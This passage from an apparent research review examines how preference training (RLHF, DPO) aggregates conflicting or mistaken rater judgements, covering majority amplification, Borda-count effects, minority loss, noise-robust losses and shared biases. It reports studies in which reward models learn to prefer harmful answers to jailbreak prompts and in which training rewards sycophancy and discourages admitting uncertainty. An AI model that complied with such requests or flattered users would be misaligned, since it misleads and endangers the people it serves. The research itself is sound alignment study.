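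| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result for RLHF and DPO, and report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, a model gives nearly all of its probability to the answer preferred by a 51% majority.

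Real models seldom start by giving two answers equal probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, generated two answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities the starting model gave them. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer often had almost all of the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each added word makes a text less probable. If the starting model gives B 99% of the time, training on a 60% majority for A at β = 0.1 raises A's share only to 37%.

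Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this problem, in which the starting model's biases override what the reward model has learned. This can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Raheja and Pochhi use the same term for what happens when the penalty is weak or absent and the model gives only the highest-scoring answer. The formula allows both kinds of collapse. Minority preferences are lost when β is small, but even majority preferences can be lost if the starting model strongly favors a different answer.

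Neither kind of collapse requires people to disagree. If every rater were unsure and chose A six times out of ten, the model would still give A 98% of the time. So disagreement doesn't cause the amplification, but it determines how many people are worse off because of it.

Amplification can make a model more reliable. Slocum and colleagues point out that when raters disagree because of random mistakes, favouring the majority removes some of the noise, as a vote does. Suppose 60% of raters recognise that A is the accurate answer to a factual question. The trained model then gives that answer 98% of the time, so it is right more often than the raters, but it would be wrong 98% of the time if 60% of them preferred the false answer.

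### Why strong feelings count for little

With more than two answers, the outcome depends on how each one fares against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training on pooled choices ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from the theory of voting. For $n$ possible answers, a convenient version is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices in which $a$ beats $b$. An answer's Borda count is thus its average rate of winning against the others.

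Training adjusts the reward model's scores until each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer any score.

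Suppose someone asks for a quick way to lose weight. Of the people who compare the answers, 80% are healthy and 20% take insulin, for whom fasting can be dangerous. The three answers are a three-day fasting plan, the same plan with a long warning for people on insulin, and one that only says to see a doctor. The values below are invented, and everyone picks the answer that is worth more to them.

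| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan alone | 10 | −100 | −12 | 0.80 |
| Plan with warning | 9 | 8 | 8.8 | 0.60 |
| See a doctor | 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.10 |

The plan without a warning wins, although it is the worst answer on average and seriously harms a fifth of the people. Leaving out the warning makes the answer one point better for the healthy majority and 108 points worse for the others, but each person has only one vote in each comparison.

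Borda count can also overrule a majority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and answer C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But 90% prefer B to C, which raises B's Borda count to 0.65, above A's 0.60, so training gives B the highest score.

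*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a related case with summaries of different lengths. A third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average value across users, yet DPO ranks it first. The effect on the model can be small, however, because the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each rival in this example. If the model starts out equally likely to write each summary, training at β = 0.1 would raise the medium summary's share from a third to about 36%. A model trained on the true average values would write it less than 2% of the time.

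The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about the best of three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two. This dependence remains even with unlimited comparisons. A developer could therefore change a model's behaviour by changing the mix of answers compared, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

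Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four replies as competing answers and estimated how much each political group favoured each one. Borda count put the third reply on the scale first, although every group ranked it second or third. Averaging over users instead put "not at all likely" first. A modest change in how often each reply appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner.

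Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that Borda count and average value agree if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under mild conditions on the distribution's shape. Ordinary inattention might come close to meeting these conditions. The insulin example doesn't, because people differ far more about the plan without a warning than about the other two answers.

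A better formula cannot always recover the average from the same choices either. Suppose answer A is worth nothing to anyone, while B is worth 3 to half of all people and −1 to the other half. B is better on average, but the choices split evenly. They would also split evenly if B were worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, and then B would be worse on average. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that having each person choose the best of three answers once is enough to recover the average, provided that each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features.

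### Mixed criteria and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested whether hidden context makes a model less safe. They trained Llama-2-7B reward models on the helpfulness labels in Anthropic HH, on the harmlessness labels, and on both together. They then took 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's refusals. In each pair, one answer was safe and the other complied with the harmful request. A reward model that scores the harmful answer higher would teach a chatbot to give it.

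They also tried their own method, distributional preference learning, on the combined labels. It gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, so an answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range. They then judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range.

| Training labels and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Chose the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
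|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of ten possible scores, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Training on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels produced a much less safe model than training on harmlessness labels alone. But the reward model trained only on harmlessness labels judged helpfulness no better than chance, and the mixture halved the jailbreak rate compared with helpfulness labels alone. So conflict did not simply make a good reward model worse.

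The cautious version is better evidence, since it used the same labels and roughly halved the jailbreak rate while only slightly reducing helpfulness. But the improvement came from the caution, because when the researchers used the average of each range instead, the harmful answer scored higher 32.1% of the time, more often than with standard training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also had to change the labels to produce a conflict. Reward models trained on the original labels could infer from the prompt which criterion applied, and they scored responses to dangerous requests by harmlessness and responses to ordinary ones by helpfulness, as a developer would want. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original rater, it agreed with the human label only 63% of the time, so the relabelling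 may have added errors as well as conflict.

The results support the narrow claim that a reward model can learn to score unsafe answers above safe ones if it cannot identify the criterion behind a label. However, the conflict was between two sets of instructions, and the researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them.

### What sharing a model costs a minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, call their central theorem an impossibility result. They compare a reward model fitted to everyone's choices with one fitted to a single group $u$, and show that their weights must differ by at least a certain amount:

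$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\phi^*$ is the set of weights for the whole population, $\phi_u^*$ is the set for the group, $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the population, and $D$ caps the size of the reward model's features. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preference probabilities. If one group makes up 80% of the raters and the other 20%, the guaranteed mismatch is four times as large for the smaller group.

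The theorem uses this mismatch to set a minimum on the group's loss relative to a language model trained only on the group's preferences. This minimum is proportional to 1/β², so it grows as β shrinks. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a finite number of groups and rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features.

The impossibility result is less damning than its name suggests. If two groups want opposite things, no shared model can serve each group as well as a separate model could, whatever the training method. The theorem sets a lower limit on how much worse a shared model must do, but it doesn't show that RLHF does worse than that limit requires.

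Chakraborty and colleagues tested how RLHF balances the preferences of different groups. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different tastes in style, then varied the ratio of the groups in the training data for a single reward model.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
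| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2:1, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained Tulu 2 7B with these reward models and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model. The model trained on the 10:1 mixture won 45% of the comparisons by the minority's standards, so preference training had left this group slightly worse off. Their method learns a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to help whichever group is currently worst off. The model trained this way won 60% by the same standards, which suggests that much of the minority's loss was avoidable.

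In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how DPO affects minority preferences. They used GPT-3.5 to turn survey questions on global issues into short dialogues, with opinions in the proportions found in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. They trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on these dialogues and tracked the *reward margin*, which is the implied score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The margin rose during training for the most common opinion on a question, but stayed negative and kept falling for the least common one.

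Some of the fall in margin is what accurate learning would produce. If 60% of people choose A over B, a model that fits them perfectly scores A 0.41 points higher than B. The margin is then +0.41 on labels that favour A and −0.41 on labels that favour B, and no set of scores can make both positive. Yao and colleagues' more telling finding is that the model's overall mix of opinions moved further from the population's as DPO went on. They call the match between the two "calibration", but a model could match public opinion exactly and still be badly calibrated about facts.

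### How far from the best possible average?

A model could disappoint minorities and still do well on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) examine whether preference-trained models do well even on average. They define a training method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people can end up with half the average value that was possible.

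In their model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number κ sets how closely choices follow values. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty.) At κ = 1, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and at κ = 5 this rises to 99%. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

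$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5 at κ = 10. The limit holds even with infinitely many people.

The proof relies on a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose κ = 5 and one special answer is worth 1 to about 9% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0.04 to the other 91% and nothing to the small group. Every answer then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so nothing in the data distinguishes the special answer from the others, even though its average value is about 2.5 times as high.

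Some distortion is therefore unavoidable with this kind of data, but RLHF and DPO add more. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, their worst-case distortion is higher than the limit above. It is at least roughly κ when κ is large, and at most the square of the limit, which is about 6.4 at κ = 5. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), achieves the limit exactly. It looks for a model that no other permitted model would beat in head-to-head comparisons.

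With the penalty in place, the worst case for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with κ. This happens when one answer appears in nearly all the comparisons but the starting model almost never gives it. The reward model then learns about the other answers mainly from how they compare with that one, and it can rank them badly against each other. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case can be when the compared answers come from the starting model, as in the standard RLHF recipe, so the exponential result may have little bearing on ordinary training.

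These are worst cases for a single prompt, and real disagreements may be milder. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, estimated distortion from people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, NLHF had an average distortion of 1.28, so the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have been worth 28% more to it than the mix from NLHF. A method that served different mixes to different groups reduced this to 1.08. The loss is far from exponential, though tastes in coffee may be a poor guide to disagreements about chatbots.

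### From badly served to unreliable

All these results measure how well a model satisfies people, so connecting them to reliability takes a separate argument. Distortion, for example, depends on how much people value an answer, and someone may value a flattering falsehood highly. A model could have a distortion of 1, the best possible, and still tell everyone what they want to hear.

The evidence partly connects conflicting preferences to safety problems. The jailbreak experiment shows that mixed criteria can lead a reward model to prefer harmful answers. The toxicity results of Thakkar and colleagues are similar for one of their two models, but both experiments mixed instructions rather than the preferences of different people. The insulin example shows how a conflict between people could have the same effect, but it is only an example.

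Slocum and colleagues offer a mechanism for poor calibration. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will look confident whether or not that answer is right. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, limits this concentration and improves calibration on multiple-choice tests. But the mechanism depends on a small β. If β is fixed and the model starts with even odds between answers, disagreement among raters makes it less confident than agreement would, so conflict seems an unlikely cause of overconfidence.

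None of these results shows that conflicting preferences make models less truthful. Amplifying the majority's choices improves accuracy when most raters recognise the accurate answer and reduces it when they don't. If only experts can spot an error, they may well be a minority whose choices training overrides. But the other raters may want an accurate answer just as much and fail to recognise it. Their disagreement with the experts would then come from a difference in knowledge, which would produce the same falsehood even if everyone wanted the truth.

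Stereotyping could follow the pattern of the insulin example. Most raters might slightly prefer a joke that insults a small group, while the group's members object strongly. Borda count would then favour the joke. This could plausibly make a model biased, but none of these studies measured stereotyping or privacy.

Sycophancy fits the hypothesis least well. Suppose half of all users hold one political view, half hold the opposite, and each prefers answers that agree with them. Neither view gains a general advantage, but agreeing with whoever is asking wins every comparison because all the users share that preference.

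## The case that labelling errors are the cause

A rater who is tired, has misread the instructions or knows nothing about the subject still has to pick one of the two answers, so a choice doesn't always show what the rater wants. The argument from conflicting preferences treats every choice as if it did. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* counts a label as an error when the rater had an invalid reason for it, such as sloppiness, a misunderstanding or a fault in the interface. On this view, people may want much the same things from a chatbot, and much of the apparent diversity in their preferences comes from labelling errors.

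Ghafouri and colleagues think many labels don't record a preference at all. They cite research from 1964 in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and many gave what amounted to random answers. Raters judging whether an unfamiliar kind of answer is harmful may do the same. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency skews the ratings in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. But the raters who seem inconsistent may also hold different views from the rest, in which case leaving them out removed some real diversity along with the errors.

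### What random errors do

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the share of noisy pairs in real datasets at 20% to 40%, a figure they take from earlier work. To see what random errors on that scale would do, suppose that a share $p$ of raters would prefer answer A to answer B on careful reflection, and that a share η of all labels then lands on the wrong answer by pure chance. The observed share for A is

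$$\tilde p = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\eta)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

If 80% of raters prefer A and η = 0.2, the observed share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The second form of the equation shows that random errors pull the result towards 50% but can't push it past 50% unless more than half of the labels are wrong. The formula for the best model π* then gives the following shares, again with even starting odds:

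| Labels flipped (η) | Observed share for A | A's lead in score | Model gives A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 1.05 | 74% | 99.997% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.75 | 68% | 99.95% |
| 0.4 | 56% | 0.24 | 56% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Because a small β amplifies the majority, the model still gives the better answer almost every time even when a fifth of the labels are wrong. Random errors are therefore a poor explanation for a systematic flaw. They can make training less effective and leave the model closer to its starting point, but they don't push it towards flattery or stereotypes in particular.

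The calculation assumes many labels for each pair, but most datasets have only one. A single wrong label therefore trains the model towards the worse answer, and DPO updates the model most strongly on pairs where its ranking disagrees with the label. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data and training Llama 3.2 3B on it with DPO. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's 85.4% of the time with no added flips, 80.4% with 20% of labels flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. As the formula predicts, training still improved the model, but by less when more labels were flipped.

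Their remedy changes the loss. If Δ is the chosen answer's lead in score over the rejected one, they minimise

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{\hat\eta}{1-\hat\eta}$$

where $\hat\eta$ is the developer's guess at the error rate. With $a = 0$ this is the ordinary loss, which grows without limit as the model ranks a pair more and more wrongly. With $\hat\eta$ = 0.2 it never exceeds 1.39, so training eventually gives up on pairs that contradict everything else in the data. The win rate with 40% of labels flipped rose from 69.8% to 85.6%.

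The figure also rose from 85.4% to 90.8% when no extra labels were flipped, which Wang and colleagues attribute to errors already in the data. But their theory assumes that one answer in each pair is certainly better, so if people's tastes differ 70–30, it counts the minority's 30% of labels as errors. A loss function that discounts pairs that contradict the rest will also discount sincere minority choices.

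### Errors that point one way

Mistakes can do more damage when they depend on what the answers contain. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, describe the observed choices as a mixture:

$$p^{\mathrm{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p^* + \varepsilon\, p^{b}$$

Here $p^*$ is the share of people who would choose an answer on its merits, $p^b$ is the share who would choose it under some bias, and ε is the share of labels that the bias affects. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the shorter of two answers if they read both, but a fifth of the labels come from people who skim and always pick the longer one. The shorter answer's share of the labels is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48, so the longer answer gets the majority even though four-fifths of the labels come from people who read both. Random errors would have to affect more than half of the labels to reverse the result.

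*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance that a label is flipped vary from pair to pair. Suppose raters find long technical answers so confusing that they record the wrong choice 70% of the time. When 80% of raters truly prefer one answer, only 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of the labels will favour it. If such pairs make up a tenth of the data and raters make no mistakes elsewhere, only 7% of all labels are wrong, yet the reward model learns the opposite of what most raters want on every question of this type. A dataset's overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm its errors cause.

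Experiments with artificially flipped labels also support this explanation. Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to features such as the answers' length and trained Pythia-1B with DPO. On HH_Golden, a variant of Anthropic's data, flipping 10% of the labels cut the win rate against the SFT model from 87% to 34%, so preference training had made the model worse. On UltraFeedback, the same share of flips lowered the win rate by only about seven points. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the unusually wide gap between chosen and rejected answers in HH_Golden.

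Labelling errors that consistently favour one kind of answer could explain a systematic flaw in a model. For instance, raters without medical knowledge might choose the more confident of two diagnoses, which would train the model to sound confident. But if most raters make the same mistake about the same kind of answer, the mistake is a shared rater bias. Labelling error is a separate explanation from shared bias only when the mistakes are random or come from a minority of careless or uninformed raters.

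### Why one label per pair is not enough

In the necklace example, firm tastes and random clicking produced the same 60–40 split, and so would identical people who are each unsure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can tell such causes apart, however many labels it uses. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) faces the same problem when estimating how attentively chatbot users compare answers, and suggests collecting a few dozen careful expert labels as a benchmark.

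Asking the same people again breaks the tie. Let $D_{\mathrm{diff}}$ be the chance that two different raters disagree about a pair, and $D_{\mathrm{same}}$ the chance that one rater gives different answers on two occasions. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\mathrm{diff}} - D_{\mathrm{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where τ measures lasting differences between raters. To be exact, it is the variance across raters of their average choice, with +1 for A and −1 for B. Three crowds that all split 60–40 give different results:

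| Crowd | Two raters disagree | One rater changes answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with firm, opposite tastes | 48% | 0% | 48 points |
| Identical people, all unsure | 48% | 48% | 0 points |
| 20% choose A after careful reading, 80% click at random | 48% | 40% | 8 points |

The last crowd shows a limit of the method. Its eight-point gap is real and lasting, but it reflects a difference in care, since everyone who read the answers chose A. A consistent misreading of the instructions would widen the gap too, and Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that a stable disagreement need not be a difference in values.

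Forced choices also hide people who see no difference between the answers. An "abstain" button would reveal them. Measuring all this for a single pair takes far more labels than anyone collects. The simulations in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* used 512 anonymous labels for each question, plus up to 64 repeats. But a developer who only wants the average gap over a whole dataset could manage with a few labels on each of several thousand pairs.

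Adding raters without having anyone judge the same pair twice helps less, because it identifies the contested pairs but not the cause of the disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of detecting sexism in Arabic text, cites evidence that disagreement about the meaning of sentences persists as more ratings come in. That persistence doesn't establish that raters have different views, because a crowd of identical, unsure people would also keep splitting 60–40.

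Background information about the raters provides a better clue. Carelessness alone is unlikely to make one nationality or age group consistently prefer brief answers. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses this idea in a statistical model that discards erratic labels but keeps consistent disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining raters' labels. Even such disagreements can be ambiguous, since groups may differ in expertise as well as taste. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts label each pair, so a difference between these groups could come from the experts' knowledge.

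Few datasets allow any of these checks. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), no two people in PRISM rated the same item, and HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, studied a small reward model trained on about 160,800 pairs from Anthropic HH and other data. In 26% of the pairs, the model scored the answer that the human had rejected higher. GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled every answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, gave both answers the same labels in 73% of pairs, and Revel and colleagues often couldn't tell them apart either. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked against the human both before and after training on Anthropic's data, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked with the human both times.

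This looks like evidence of widespread labelling error, but Revel and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may be too inaccurate to distinguish similar answers. The yes-or-no labels also partly explain the 73%, because two helpful answers count as equal even if one is much better. Each pair had only one human label, so the researchers could not check whether a second person would have agreed.

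### Methods that estimate the errors

If error is the main problem, correcting for it should produce better models. *Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization* (RGPO), which Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, is the most direct attempt to do this with real disagreement. It first estimates how far to trust each rater, using an approach from 1979 that, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains, infers the true labels and the raters' reliability together. The probability that the true label of a pair is $t$ (A, B or a tie) is proportional to

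$$f_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where $f_t$ is how common that label is overall, $y_j$ is what rater $j$ chose, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$ is the estimated chance that rater $j$ makes this choice when $t$ is correct. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B are equally common and ties are impossible, the products are 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 for A and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 for B, so B is correct with a probability of 80%. The algorithm then updates each rater's estimated accuracy to fit these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

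RGPO drops the pairs it judges to be ties and multiplies the DPO loss on each remaining pair by a weight that depends on how far the reliable raters agree:

$$w = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\big), \qquad s = 1 - H$$

$H$ is the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote, and λ controls how steeply the weight rises. With λ = 1 and equally reliable raters, a 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and a 5–0 vote gets 0.88. The weight never falls below one half, so contested pairs still count substantially.

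Most of the benefit came from the estimated labels. For Llama 3 8B trained on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.55% with DPO to 38.30% with RGPO. Without the weights it was 37.48%, but without the reliability estimates it was 35.77%, hardly better than DPO. The estimates also raised the share of pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, so much of the method's effect may come from leaving out pairs on which people disagreed.

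That would help whether the disagreement came from error or from taste. RGPO counts raters as reliable if they tend to match the inferred consensus, so a rater who consistently prefers brief answers will look unreliable when most others prefer long ones. HelpSteer2's raters are anonymous, so Huang and colleagues treated the labels at each position in the list as if they came from one person.

The *flipping-aware DPO* of Xu and colleagues needs only one label per pair. It estimates the chance ε that the label is flipped from the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the gap between their implied scores. It then replaces the probability $p$ in the DPO loss with $(1-ε)p + ε(1-p)$. A pair with ε = 0.5 has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the update can reverse, so the model learns to prefer the answer marked as rejected. Training alternates between updating the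 flip estimates and updating the language model.

With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 56.1% to 68.5%, but the test favoured the method because the artificial flips came from the same kind of formula that it fits. Without added flips, Pythia-1B's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9% with the method and 67.0% with DPO. On HH_Golden, it was 88.7% with the method and 87.0% with DPO. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so results on it can't show how often people make mistakes.

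To use the *multi-source noise* method of Afzali and colleagues, the developer must know the likely biases in advance and collect a small set of examples of each. The developer adds a trigger word to the prompts in those examples, such as a made-up tag meaning "be longer", and trains the model to show the bias whenever the trigger appears. In the main training run, the loss pushes the model's ordinary answers away from its triggered ones.

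| Method | Errors in the test | What the test measured | Result, compared with plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGPO (Huang and colleagues) | Real disagreement, on helpfulness only | Win rates | 38.3% against 35.6% |
| Flipping-aware DPO (Xu and colleagues) | Artificial flips | Win rates and accuracy on held-out pairs | 68.5% against 56.1%, with 40% flipped |
| Multi-source noise (Afzali and colleagues) | Artificial liking for long or harmful answers | Win rates, length and harmfulness | Harmfulness of 2.54 against 3.51, with 5% affected |
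| Filtering by attention (Cai and Li) | Simulated users | Win rates, a knowledge test and a maths test | Win rate of 67% against 63% |

Of the four studies, only Afzali and colleagues measured a dimension of reliability directly, and they had added the harmful labels to the data themselves. Their method lowered harmfulness at every noise level they tried. In the length experiment, however, a simpler correction for random flips did better on win rates, with 57% against 49% when 30% of the data was biased. None of the four studies measured sycophancy, stereotyping or calibration.

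Win rates are a weak substitute, because they mostly come from AI judges. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, one of the two benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used. With this prompt, the AI judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where human raters disagreed, about as often as on pairs where they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a model should refuse, the judge chose the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A method could therefore raise a model's win rate while making the model less safe.

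### Disagreements that have reasons

Zhang and colleagues also reply most directly to the view that labelling errors cause the disagreement. They read samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
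|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement reflects individual taste, with length, complexity or an unclear request playing a part in over 75% of cases. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters thought one answer was significantly better than the other, while others thought it was significantly worse.

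But the taxonomy shows only that most disagreements could have a sensible reason, because Zhang and colleagues examined the answers and not the raters. A reader cannot detect a careless click from the answers, and none of the ten categories covers one. If one answer has 356 words and the other has 53, a reader can always attribute a disagreement to length, even if one of the raters was not paying attention. Three of the researchers labelled the same new pairs independently and agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.59, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

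A second experiment is harder to explain by purely random error. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer, then used the spread to identify pairs on which people disagreed. Their best models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If mistakes were equally likely on every pair, the text would be of little use in predicting disagreement. Mistakes that depend on content could still produce these results, since long or technical answers are harder to judge.

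Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on the same task. They gave the winning answer about as large a lead on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even after training on every rater's label instead of the majority's. The calculation for a single pair, in which both error and conflict shrink the lead, therefore doesn't describe these models. One likely reason is that a reward model is trained on few labels for any one pair and relies on patterns from the whole dataset. If longer answers usually win, it will favour the longer answer by a wide margin even when raters disagree.

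"Mistakes in an answer" is the category that matters most for truthfulness, and it accounts for 14% and 24% of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites this work as showing that fewer than a quarter of disagreements are pure labelling error, but the category describes flaws in the answers, which some raters miss and others forgive. A rater who misses a false statement gives the same label as one who forgives it because the explanation is clear. The first rater needs more expertise or time, while the second has a real preference, and training on it makes the model less truthful.

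## The case that biases shared by raters are the cause

On this view, the harm comes from preferences that raters share. If they all like being agreed with, training will reward agreement, and a chatbot can learn to flatter users even if no rater ever clicks carelessly. The same goes for longer answers, neat formatting or a confident tone. A group of raters who never disagreed would therefore produce the same flaws as a mixed one.

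### Tastes that raters have in common

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for the features that make an answer more likely to win a comparison. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, had GPT-5 describe each difference, and measured how much it changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. Direct, on-topic answers and answers with structured formatting won more often across the datasets. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points.

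Other tastes conflicted between datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and slang, which the raters for Anthropic HH and PRISM disliked. Answers that refused a request lost 31 points on Chatbot Arena, while answers that went along with a violent or illegal request lost 14 in Anthropic HH. If a developer pools these datasets, the opposite tastes partly cancel and the shared ones remain. One of these is a liking for direct answers. In Anthropic HH, answers that expressed uncertainty or dodged the question lost 14 points, so training on those choices discourages a model from admitting doubt.

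Most people seem to like agreement too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, who either read about someone else's quarrel or discussed one of their own with a chatbot. In both, participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, although those responses left them less willing to make amends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the other participants to say their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

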